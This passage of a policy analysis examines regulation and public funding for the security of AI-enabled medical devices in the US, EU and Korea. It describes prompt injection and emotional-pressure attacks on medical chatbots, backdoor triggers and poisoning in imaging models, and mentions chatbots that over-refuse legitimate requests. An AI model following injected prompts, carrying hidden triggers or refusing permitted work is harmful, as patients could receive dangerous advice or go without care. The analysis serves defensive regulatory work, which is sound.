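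The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark test, one of which directly tests security. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), testers would try to push a device beyond its intended use with hostile prompts, prompt injection, emotional pressure and long conversations. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. This is a sensible addition, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing every request, which would make it useless to patients.

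The tests would apply to the finished product rather than the foundation model alone, which matters because the surrounding software can limit the harm from an attack. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. A malicious prompt might distort the conversation but should not be able to rewrite the protocol. It could still cause harm if false information from the conversation reached the protocol.

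The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare submissions, has supported this since 2024, arguing that a premarket study covers only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring might need new legal authority.

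The trade could work well for ordinary errors. If a new scanner makes a model less accurate, monthly checks on a sample of patients should reveal the problem. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor that affects one patient in 100,000, or an attack on one person's insulin. Monitoring would be more useful for security if the manufacturer also repeated its attack tests with newly published methods.

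The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In one of the longer responses, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for test standards written together with industry and requirements that rise gradually with risk. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design products around those boundaries. Security tests would have the same problem. If only devices that recommend an action had to pass a prompt injection test, a company might avoid the test by rewording "take 3 units" as "patients like you often take 3 units".

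### What the public summaries reveal

In data up to April 2025, Mitra and colleagues found that over 65 percent of the public summaries for AI-enabled devices included no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Security risk assessments were first mentioned in a summary in 2014, and such mentions have since become more common.

A manufacturer may have assessed a device's security even if the summary of its submission does not mention it. For the most common type of submission, the summary mainly explains how the new device resembles one already on sale, and a company has some reason to keep its security methods out of a public document.

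Many of the devices also predate the current rules. The FDA's list had 692 entries when it covered decisions up to July 2023, and 1,016 at the end of 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the devices in the review had reached the market before the FDA began refusing incomplete submissions. Counting only devices submitted since October 2023 would be a fairer test of Section 524B.

The researchers' conclusion that most existing methods are inadequate for connected AI-enabled devices is their own judgement, and they have developed an alternative. Their argument that these methods overlook the peripherals is sound, but another team might have accepted some of the assessments they rejected.

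The FDA could ask manufacturers to add a paragraph to each summary stating which attacks they tested, who ran the tests and whether the tests included the peripherals. This would take little work and give buyers more information while revealing little to attackers.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Many older devices may stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to state the minimum protection that a hospital's network must provide. Notified bodies, which are private organisations paid by the manufacturer, check that all but the lowest-risk devices meet these requirements.

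A 2019 guidance document gives the details. Manufacturers are expected to supply security risk records, vulnerability assessments and test reports, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026). The guidance recommends but does not require tests in which someone tries to break into the device. Ostermann and colleagues report that notified bodies often treat these tests as compulsory, so a manufacturer that relied on the text alone could lack evidence its notified body expects.

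European law is more explicit than American law about attacks on models. Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specify a test or a pass mark. Technical standards are meant to supply those details, and delays in writing them are a main reason the European Commission wanted more time before the rules apply.

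Article 15 does not yet bind device makers. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028.

A second proposal, from December 2025, would change the device rules themselves. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could introduce similar requirements through device law. Manufacturers would then follow one set of rules instead of two overlapping ones, but they might wait longer to learn what protection against adversarial examples and poisoning they must provide.

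Atmaca and colleagues reviewed 76 standards and guidance documents. They found that the ones on data quality and bias only partly support the EU's requirements, and that none of those was written for medical devices. Manufacturers therefore have no agreed medical format for proving where their training images came from.

### Korea and the reporting of intrusions

Korea's premarket guideline lists security requirements, and every applicant must meet each one or explain why it doesn't apply. For AI-enabled devices, the guideline also includes an instruction to select or add suitable "AI security" checks, but it doesn't specify them. In January 2025, Korea published a guideline on generative AI devices, before the United States or the EU did. It calls for manufacturers to identify threats unique to generative AI, but the example hazards that Jung and Son summarize are mostly ordinary failures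 such as invented facts, poor data and overconfident users.

Korea differs most in what it requires after sale:

| | United States | European Union | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Named in a draft guidance | Named in the AI Act, but not yet binding on devices | A general instruction to add checks |
| Intrusion that affects a device but injures no one | Reporting is usually voluntary | Usually outside device reporting | The manufacturer must report it |

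Under Korean law, a manufacturer must notify the regulator, hospitals and users of any electronic intrusion that affects a digital medical product's safety, effectiveness or performance. In the United States and the EU, device regulators mainly receive reports of events that injured someone or could have. Jung and Son found that other intrusions and vulnerabilities tend to be reported to cybersecurity agencies instead, or not at all.

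According to its *Cybersecurity* page, the FDA knows of no injuries or deaths from the incidents behind its safety warnings, and of no deliberate attack on a specific device in clinical use. This may be less reassuring than it seems, because if an intruder altered glucose readings for a week and the patient noticed in time, the manufacturer might have no duty to tell the FDA. Korea's rule could eventually provide better evidence, though Jung and Son expect its breadth to make it hard to apply.

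### The case for compulsory attack tests

Several researchers want regulators to require tests of the model itself. Abtahi and colleagues note that approval rules rarely demand tests for adversarial robustness. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* makes the same point about existing rules, which concentrate on bias and normal operating conditions. JAMA Network Open's *Vulnerability of large language models to prompt injection when providing medical advice* describes a simulation in which malicious prompts could lead commercial language models to give dangerous recommendations, and calls for adversarial robustness tests before clinical use. The simulation tested language models rather than authorised devices, so it shows why a test is needed but doesn't show how many products would fail.

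A common minimum standard for security testing would help buyers most. If every mammography product had to be tested against the same attacks, hospitals could compare the results as easily as they compare accuracy. Honest manufacturers would no longer lose sales to competitors that merely claimed to be secure, and no company would fall behind by taking time to test, because its rivals would have to test too.

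Parts of such a test are already cheap. In the audit experiment described earlier, AI agents tested small models for less than a dollar each. A manufacturer could also replay false glucose readings through its dosing software at little cost, without attacking the model. Selling an insulin app that nobody has tested this way seems hard to justify.

Tests for poisoning are much less conclusive. A tester could put a white square in every corner of a chest X-ray and still miss a backdoor that responds to a faint pattern of noise. A clean result would mean only that the tester had found no trigger. Regulators would learn more by asking for records of where the training data and base model came from.

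### Objections to compulsory tests

A fixed test soon becomes outdated. The chest X-ray detector that Levy's team later broke would have passed easily if the rules had specified only the attack it was designed to stop. Manufacturers would also design their defenses around the published test.

One remedy is a law that requires testing but leaves the choice of attacks to a document that the regulator revises every year. Another could be to have independent organisations run benchmarks and maintain the test data, a possibility the FDA raises in its discussion paper, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Such an organisation could keep its test images secret and replace them regularly. It could also design an attack for each product, which is slower and more expensive than running a standard set of attacks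 but much closer to what a determined attacker would do.

The cost of testing falls hardest on small companies. Suppose an adaptive test by outside experts costs $100,000. A manufacturer that sells 2,000 devices pays $50 for each one, while a start-up that sells 50 pays $2,000. Exempting small companies would let some dangerous devices skip the test, because a start-up's insulin app can injure a patient as badly as a large company's. Basing the requirement on the harm a wrong answer could cause would make more sense. An insulin controller might need an adaptive test, while a program that sorts routine scans might need only the cheap standard tests.

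A compulsory pass mark for robustness could also make devices worse. Some manufacturers would reach it through adversarial training, which would make their devices miss more disease in genuine images. If attacks are rare, the added robustness would not justify the missed disease. Requiring manufacturers to run the tests and disclose the results would avoid this problem, because the regulator could weigh poor robustness against good accuracy and any safeguards that protect images before they reach the model.

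Some critics expect more paperwork without better security. Ostermann and colleagues cite experts who consider existing guidance superficial and think it raises costs without making devices safer. The team's own count partly supports the complaint. Of the 156 requirements it found in the EU guidance, 39 concerned documentation and instructions, compared with 29 of 141 in the FDA's. The EU document covered these topics in great detail but was vague about technical protection.

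Nobody has measured whether devices became harder to attack after these rules took effect. A regulator could find out by commissioning the same break-in tests on a sample of devices from before and after October 2023. Until then, the best argument for compulsory tests is that reviewers can check the results, whereas a written security policy may describe work that nobody did.

### Who would judge the results

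A test report is useful only if someone at the regulator can recognise when the attack used in the test was weak. A manufacturer can make a fragile model look robust by testing it with a weak attack or a short search, and a reviewer trained in medicine or ordinary software security might not notice.

The FDA may need fairly few staff to review attack tests. Its list has 335 AI-enabled devices from 2025. If a specialist spent 20 hours on the attack tests for each, the work would take 6,700 hours a year, or about four full-time staff. This rough estimate leaves out rejected submissions and follow-up questions. Recruiting the staff is probably the greater difficulty, because people who can design adaptive attacks can earn far more at AI companies.

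Recent job cuts at the FDA might make specialists with other offers hesitate to join, even if its device reviewers stay. In February 2025, the agency dismissed staff from its device centre, including people who reviewed AI products, and within days asked many of them to return. That spring, the US health department announced about 3,500 further job cuts at the FDA, though it said that device reviewers would be spared.

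Outside laboratories could do much of the technical work, but a laboratory that manufacturers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. The FDA could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning a laboratory to each submission and occasionally having a second one repeat the test. It would still need a few experts of its own to decide which laboratories to trust.

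## Public funding for attack and defence research

A regulator can require a manufacturer to test its own device, but someone still has to create the test data, equip the laboratories and find out which defences work. Companies have little reason to pay for work that their competitors can also use. Governments in the United States and Europe fund some of this work, but mostly to find and repair ordinary software flaws. They have spent very little on studying attacks against the models inside medical devices.

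### What companies leave unfunded

In the earlier example, a $1 million set of manipulated scans would save each of ten manufacturers $300,000, so none of them would pay for it alone. An owner could try to recover the cost by charging for access. But a high price would exclude start-ups and universities, which can least afford their own tests, even though each extra user costs the owner almost nothing. The owner would also have to pay to replace the set regularly.

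A device laboratory can charge its users more easily, since only one team at a time can take apart an insulin pump, but most users have small budgets. If a laboratory costs $1.5 million a year and 20 university groups can each pay $30,000, their fees cover only $600,000. Patients gain the most from the research but don't pay for the laboratory, and a manufacturer may not want to support tests that could embarrass it.

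A company that invents a good defence can profit by selling devices that contain it. Publishing the details would help its competitors and let attackers study the design, but keeping them secret would prevent proper outside tests. Companies have even less reason to publish a defence that failed, although doing so could save others from repeating the mistake.

### Who bears the risk of failure

Governments can pay for such work in several ways:

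| Form of funding | Who loses money if the work fails | Who can usually use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The public | Anyone, if the researchers publish it |
| Milestone contract | The public for completed stages, the contractor for the rest | Depends on the contract |
| Prize | The competitors | Depends on the rules |
| Matched company funding | The public and the company | Often only the company |
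| Tax relief | Mostly the company | The company |
| Purchase commitment | The developer | Buyers of the product |

Suppose a new defence needs $200,000 for design, $300,000 for a prototype and $500,000 for a hospital trial, and the prototype fails. Under a grant, the public loses the $500,000 spent on the design and prototype. Under a milestone contract, the agency pays $200,000 for the completed design and the contractor loses the $300,000 spent on the prototype.

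A prize costs the agency nothing if everyone fails. But if a team has a 30 percent chance of winning and must spend $1 million to compete, the prize has to be at least $3.3 million for the team to break even on average. A small company might not be able to afford the $1 million, however large the prize is.

Matched funding and tax relief would not produce the shared test set. If the government paid half of the $1 million, a manufacturer would still spend $500,000 to save $300,000. Tax relief worth 20 percent would leave it paying $800,000. Both kinds of support suit products whose benefits the company can keep, but the company might well have done that work without help.

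With a purchase commitment, a hospital group could promise to pay $5,000 extra for each of 1,000 devices that withstand an adaptive attack by independent testers. This would create a $5 million reward for security and give buyers a test they can trust in place of the manufacturer's claims. The commitment wouldn't pay for research that produces knowledge rather than a product. Grants seem the best way to fund test sets and attack research, while milestone contracts suit tools that hospitals will eventually install.

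### ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is a US government agency that funds ambitious health research. In May 2024, ARPA-H announced a programme called UPGRADE and said it would invest more than $50 million in tools to help hospitals repair connected equipment within days. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* puts the usual time for repairs to reach health care equipment at scale at over a year in some cases. The programme has four technical areas:

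- a platform on which hospital staff can assess flaws and install repairs
- digital twins, which are software copies of hospital equipment
- methods that detect software flaws automatically
- methods that automatically develop a defence against each flaw.

If an image viewer had a flaw that let intruders alter scans, a detection tool would find it in the viewer's digital twin and another would write a repair. Staff would test the repair on the twin, then use the platform to install it when it would disrupt few patients.

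ARPA-H made the awards in autumn 2025, soon after a new director took over, according to GovCIO Media's *New ARPA-H Director Outlines Cybersecurity, Innovation Agenda*. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* gives the initial commitment as up to $43 million and describes ten teams:

| Team leader | Main work |
|---|---|
| Aarno Labs | Automatic repairs with mathematical proof that they work as specified |
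| Galois | Changes to devices and networks that block attacks |
| Georgia Tech | Emulated devices, and automatic detection and repair |
| Hawksbill | A model of how expert hackers make decisions |
| HRL | Detection that imitates expert hackers' methods |
| Northeastern University | Digital twins of a whole hospital's devices |
| Red Balloon Security | Tools to unpack and analyse device software |
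| Siemens Healthineers | Planning and installing updates at scale |
| Trail of Bits | Several alternative AI-generated repairs for each flaw |
| Vanderbilt University | A repair platform connected to digital twins |

Companies lead seven of the teams, but the three universities have large awards. Northeastern University can receive up to $19 million, Georgia Tech (2025) up to $12 million, and Vanderbilt up to $7 million, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026). Siemens Healthineers (2026) has a budget of $6.9 million for the first phase alone. These four figures total $44.9 million, more than the initial commitment to all ten teams. The universities' maximums probably include second-phase money that ARPA-H has not yet committed.

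Universities also share the work with companies, so it is hard to separate the awards into academic and corporate funding. Northeastern's partners include three security companies that will help turn its software into products, and Vanderbilt's include three device makers.

### How UPGRADE pays, and what it has produced

BidNet Direct, which reproduces the call for proposals, describes a three-year, two-phase programme. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers*, teams negotiate milestones, each with a due date, a payment and a test of completion. A team must also perform well against the programme's metrics to enter the second phase. It therefore bears some of the risk, but how much depends on whether it negotiates a fixed price or a payment based on its expenses.

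ARPA-H strongly encourages teams to make their work open source, so that anyone can use and change the code. It does not require this, and negotiates the rights with each team.

The clearest published result comes from Galois. At the programme's second hackathon, the organisers simulated the networks of small, medium and large hospitals, and the Galois team defended them against eight of nine flaws taken from real medical devices and software. Its system rearranges the network to isolate a vulnerable device, and a hardware firewall from its partner Kry10 protects equipment that no longer receives updates.

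This result is encouraging, but nine challenges are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of flaws, the true success rate could be anywhere from 52 to nearly 100 percent. The count also doesn't measure how often the defences blocked traffic that clinicians needed. At the first hackathon, all ten teams had worked on connecting their tools, which Galois called an early look at how the tools might fit together.

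None of ARPA-H's ten team descriptions mentions attacks on a device's learned model, and neither do the later announcements from Northeastern, Georgia Tech, Vanderbilt, Siemens Healthineers and Galois. Those announcements discuss AI as a tool for defenders. For example, Vanderbilt plans to use language models to build digital twins from user manuals and public code.

ARPA-H's rules did not exclude attacks on models. Applicants could choose which kinds of vulnerability to address, as long as they explained why their choices were representative of real devices and networks. However, the programme concentrates on software flaws, and a digital twin doesn't have to reproduce a device's physical behaviour. A twin of an insulin pump could reveal a flaw in the pump's radio software without showing how a false glucose reading would affect the patient, although some teams may add patient simulators.

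The programme could still protect models indirectly. The second hackathon included a flaw in software that processes DICOM images, and isolating such software could stop an attacker from replacing a scan before it reaches a model.

It is unclear whether UPGRADE will run to completion. *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026), a list by the advocacy group Research!America, put it among cancelled programmes in June. *ARPA-H Holds $1.5 Billion Budget, Bets Big on AI and Longevity* (Griffin, 2026) had reported in April that the agency ended several programmes, including some in hospital cybersecurity. But Siemens Healthineers announced its UPGRADE agreement on 10 June. ARPA-H is unlikely to have signed it under a programme it had already closed, so the list may be wrong or may reflect a partial cut.

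### Other US money for device security

ARPA-H launched the Digital Health Security project, DIGIHEALS, in August 2023 and later awarded six contracts worth up to $50 million. ExecutiveBiz names the recipients as Arizona State University, Karambit.AI, Narf Industries, SRI International, Systems & Technology Research and the University of California San Diego. They work on subjects such as automatic patching, ransomware and combining patient records.

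One output is CRASHCART, a system for restoring a hospital network after an attack. In a drill, staff used it to set up a network for a 20-bed emergency department in just under 34 minutes, according to ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses*. Restoring a network this quickly could help patients during a ransomware attack even if nobody learns how the attacker got in.

ARPA-H gave Vanderbilt a separate $2 million contract for BALAM-D, a two-year project that began in 2024. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive $2 million ARPA-H contract to improve software security* (2024) describes a system to repair device software directly when engineers don't have its source code. The system could be especially useful for devices whose manufacturers have closed. The team is working with Neuralert, which makes a stroke detector.

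The AI Cyber Challenge used prizes instead of contracts. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA (2024) announced that ARPA-H contributed $20 million for prizes and for adapting the results to medical devices and hospital systems.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven teams' systems found 54 (86 percent) of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted for the competition's final in August 2025, and patched 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. A year earlier, they had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and every finalist had to make its system open source.

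The systems cost an average of $152 per task to run, not counting two years of development. The organisers reduced the cost of competing by arranging for three AI companies to give each finalist $150,000 in credits for their models. Even so, the result is good evidence that a prize can produce tools for others to use. It is weaker evidence about medical devices, because the contest tested open-source code rather than a device in a hospital.

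### Research on attacks against models

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Pingkun Yan at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute a $550,000 grant to make medical imaging AI resist manipulation without losing accuracy, according to Dell. Yan planned to train models on relationships that hold across different groups of patients, rather than on patterns that hold only in one dataset. The project had just begun when Dell described it, around 2021, and had no results yet.

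Another NSF award supports security research for healthcare devices but not for learned models. AI Analytics lists an estimated $3.5 million for Kevin Fu, who leads Northeastern's UPGRADE project, to work on secure chips.

UPGRADE's initial commitment, DIGIHEALS and ARPA-H's share of the AI Cyber Challenge come to as much as $113 million, about 200 times Yan's grant. This ratio exaggerates the gap in funding because other grants support general research on adversarial examples, which medical researchers can use. DARPA's earlier GARD programme, for instance, developed defences and test software for many kinds of model. Work on ordinary software flaws also deserves more money, since criminals already exploit them. Still, no public programme of comparable size seems to concentrate on attacks against medical models.

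Two other ARPA-H programmes are indirectly relevant. Research!America lists PRECISE-AI as active and INDEX as cancelled. PRECISE-AI aims to detect and correct falling accuracy in clinical models. Its tools might detect a poisoned model that made many errors, but probably not one with a rarely triggered backdoor. INDEX was meant to give developers access to more varied medical images, which could also have served as a shared test set.

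### European projects and ManiMed

The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, set aside about €20 million for the security of connected medical devices and funded five projects that began around the start of 2023. Universities, hospitals and companies work together on projects such as MedSecurance, NEMECYS and CYMEDSEC, which mainly develop ways to assess risks, share security information and follow the rules. CYMEDSEC also supported Ostermann and colleagues' comparison of EU and US guidance. The funding was for connected devices in general, though the work can include attacks on models.

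Germany's Federal Office for Information Security paid for tests of medical devices already on sale. In its ManiMed project, which ran from 2019 to 2020, it hired the security company ERNW to examine ten devices, including insulin pumps, infusion pumps, patient monitors, ventilators and equipment for heart implants. The testers found more than 150 vulnerabilities, often in supporting equipment rather than the device itself, and reported them to the manufacturers.

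ManiMed gave manufacturers specific things to fix, but it did not test attacks on learned models. The project also relied on manufacturers' cooperation, so the ten products may not represent the market. A similar project could include tests of an AI-enabled insulin system with false readings and an imaging product with altered scans.

### Proposals for academic research

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2019, Marcus Comiter called for more research funding for defences and attack-resistant models, but did not propose a sum. He also wanted AI research grants to include a security assessment. This would cost little and would make developers consider attacks before settling on a design. ARPA-H could try it with ADVOCATE, its programme to develop an AI agent for heart patients.

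America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a programme with the NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to research how AI models work, how to control them and how to make them resist attacks. The plan gave no budget for the programme and did not single out medicine. Better general methods would help device makers, but someone would still have to test those methods on medical data such as mammograms and glucose readings.

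Five percent of the existing UPGRADE programme's $43 million is $2.15 million. At the invented prices used earlier, this would cover a $1 million set of manipulated scans and ten adaptive tests at $100,000 each. Universities could also use grants to borrow devices and repeat small but influential experiments, such as the trial in which three radiologists read tampered CT scans.

### Proposals for hospitals and companies

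Most specific funding proposals would help hospitals defend themselves rather than pay for research:

| Proposal | Amount | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, Senators Wyden and Warner, September 2024 | $1.3 billion | $800 million for rural and urban safety-net hospitals, then $500 million for hospitals generally |
| European Commission's hospital cybersecurity plan, January 2025 | €30 million in a call for projects that June | Hospitals and other healthcare providers |
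| Health Sector Coordinating Council's requests to Congress, July 2025 | No sum attached | Mainly providers with few resources |

The American bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In December 2025, senators reintroduced another bill, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act, which would give healthcare providers grants to improve their defences. The European plan also proposed a support centre at the EU's cybersecurity agency and vouchers to help smaller providers pay for security.

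The Health Sector Coordinating Council asked Congress for a "cyber safety net" for underserved providers and a rapid-response service run with industry (*HSCC Cybersecurity Working Testifies before Congress on Healthcare Cybersecurity Imperatives*, 2025). It also wanted suppliers to meet a higher standard of security. Its April recommendations had already warned that flaws in hospital technology could delay treatment and corrupt data (*2025 Health Industry Cybersecurity Recommendations for Government Policy and Programs*, 2025).

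Livesay (2025) reports in *Health sector calls for CISA role in developing insurance incentives* that the council also wants the US cybersecurity agency to work with state insurance regulators on incentives for organisations that follow good security practice. Greg Garcia, who directs the council's cybersecurity group, has proposed higher payments to hospitals that manage their devices more securely, according to *How the federal government could incentivize healthcare cybersecurity* in Becker's Hospital Review. If hospitals earned more by choosing secure devices, manufacturers could charge more for them.

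None of these proposals is mainly about helping manufacturers develop defences for their models. Such help would be most useful to small companies that can't afford outside testers. A government could pay the tester directly and publish a summary of the results, which would benefit buyers as well as the company. For large manufacturers, purchase commitments seem better than development subsidies because the government pays only if the device passes its tests.

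### Paying for work that companies must do anyway

Section 524B already requires makers of new connected devices to find and repair vulnerabilities, so government funding for this work may only increase their profits. Siemens Healthineers had revenue of around €23.4 billion in its 2025 financial year and could have paid for a $6.9 million project itself.

But the company's UPGRADE project goes beyond what the law requires. It will simulate how equipment updates affect patients and staff across a hospital, then suggest when to install the updates and how to rearrange appointments. Its partners include poorly funded rural hospitals. No manufacturer is legally required to provide this service to a hospital that uses equipment from dozens of companies, and many of those devices predate Section 524B.

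Nobody can tell whether Siemens Healthineers would have done the work without public money. ARPA-H could get some evidence by asking large companies to pay part of the cost, which its contracts allow. Tax relief is harder to justify on these grounds, because a company can claim it for research it had already planned.

### Whether public research arms attackers

Criminals can download the open-source systems from the AI Cyber Challenge and use them to look for flaws. They can also read published attacks on medical models. Paying for such research could therefore put patients at greater risk, at least for a time.

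However, attackers already have capable AI tools, as the intrusion through MONAI Label showed. The contest systems can repair flaws as well as find them. They work on source code, which a manufacturer has for its own product but an outsider usually doesn't. Researchers can also report flaws privately before publishing, as the contest's organisers did with the 18 real flaws. An independent body could give testers access to manipulated scans without releasing the software that made them.

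These precautions work less well for attacks on models. If researchers find a way to fool a public foundation model, its developer may have no patch to release. Even with ordinary flaws, it isn't clear how long researchers should wait to publish when many hospitals will still be vulnerable a year later.

### Capture by established organisations

The same organisations often win this money. Georgia Tech researchers belonged to the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, Trail of Bits came second, and both now lead UPGRADE teams. Vanderbilt has two ARPA-H contracts, and its partner on both is Neuralert, which a Vanderbilt researcher co-founded. One programme manager, Andrew Carney, has worked on UPGRADE, DIGIHEALS and the AI Cyber Challenge.

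Proposals can also reflect their writers' interests. The chairman of the council's cybersecurity group is head of information security at Abbott, a device maker, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026). The group has set up a committee to add recommendations for government programmes to its past and future guides. Its members know what hospitals and manufacturers need, but many could benefit from the spending they recommend.

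Public funders have good reasons to include established organisations. Few researchers know how to analyse medical devices, and manufacturers can supply the source code and equipment that university teams usually lack. Excluding manufacturers would push researchers back towards substitute models and second-hand devices. ARPA-H also asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest, and several of its UPGRADE awards went to small security companies.

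Manufacturers would still have a lot of influence over the results. ARPA-H expects teams that build digital twins to need manufacturers' permission and resources, so a company could help a friendly team and refuse a critical one. A funder could require companies that receive public money to give other qualified researchers the same access. ARPA-H's preference for open-source software doesn't guarantee this access, because a team can publish its own code without having the right to share a manufacturer's device.

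### Prototypes that no hospital adopts

Free advice and software often go unused. The HSCC Cybersecurity Working Group counted 704 views and downloads of its guide to AI cybersecurity in 2025, and 233,400 of its study of hospitals' defences. Its chairman described most of its publications as static PDFs that are hard to use in automated systems. A hospital with no security staff may not have time to install even an excellent UPGRADE tool.

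UPGRADE tries to avoid this by involving hospitals from the start. Northeastern's partners include Massachusetts General Hospital and the Michigan Center for Rural Health, and its first phase aims to emulate and protect about 1,500 pieces of equipment. ARPA-H and DARPA also added $1.4 million in prizes for contestants who integrate their systems into real software, including hospital systems.

The US government has also begun to help with adoption. In October 2026, it launched a programme of free cybersecurity help for rural hospitals (Geller, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, 2026). The health department's preparedness office still recommends basic measures first, such as prompt patching and keeping a list of equipment (ASPR, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety*, 2026). These measures would also make the more advanced tools easier to use, since a hospital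 can't isolate a device it doesn't know it owns.

It is less clear who will pay to maintain the tools after the contracts end, or who will be responsible if an automatic repair harms a patient. ARPA-H prefers systems that use the manufacturer's patches when they exist, but it also wants new defences for the remaining flaws. A hospital may hesitate to install such a defence on an insulin pump if the manufacturer hasn't approved it. Defences inside a model would be even harder to adopt, because only the manufacturer could retrain the model, test it on patients' data and obtain any approval the change needed.

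### How to measure success

Successful research should reduce patient injuries, but no injuries from attacks on medical models have been confirmed so far, so a continued count of zero would not show that the funding had helped. Papers, patches and downloads are easier to count, but they are poor measures of safety.

The Archimedes Center's *The PATCH of Asclepius*, which describes Northeastern's project, proposes to judge hospitals by how well they withstand an attack rather than by whether they follow the rules. It compares this to crash-testing cars instead of only checking that they have seat belts. UPGRADE could measure the time from a flaw's discovery to its repair in real hospitals, and compare this with the 491 days that hospitals now take on average to install critical updates. It would also need to count cancelled appointments and faulty repairs, or a team could improve its score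 by installing patches too quickly.

ARPA-H lets teams suggest their own metrics if the standard ones don't suit their work. This is reasonable for research on unfamiliar problems, but it makes teams harder to compare and lets them choose measures they expect to do well on. To measure protection against attacks on models, outside testers could attack the same devices before and after a manufacturer adopts a publicly funded defence. They would also have to report any loss of accuracy on genuine patients.

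Governments could also repeat a study like ManiMed every three years, with products that they choose at random and buy themselves. If testers with similar skills and time found fewer serious flaws in each new group of products, this would suggest that devices were improving. Better AI tools would complicate the comparison by helping later testers find flaws that earlier ones had missed. Testers could partly correct for this by retesting some of the old devices with the new tools.
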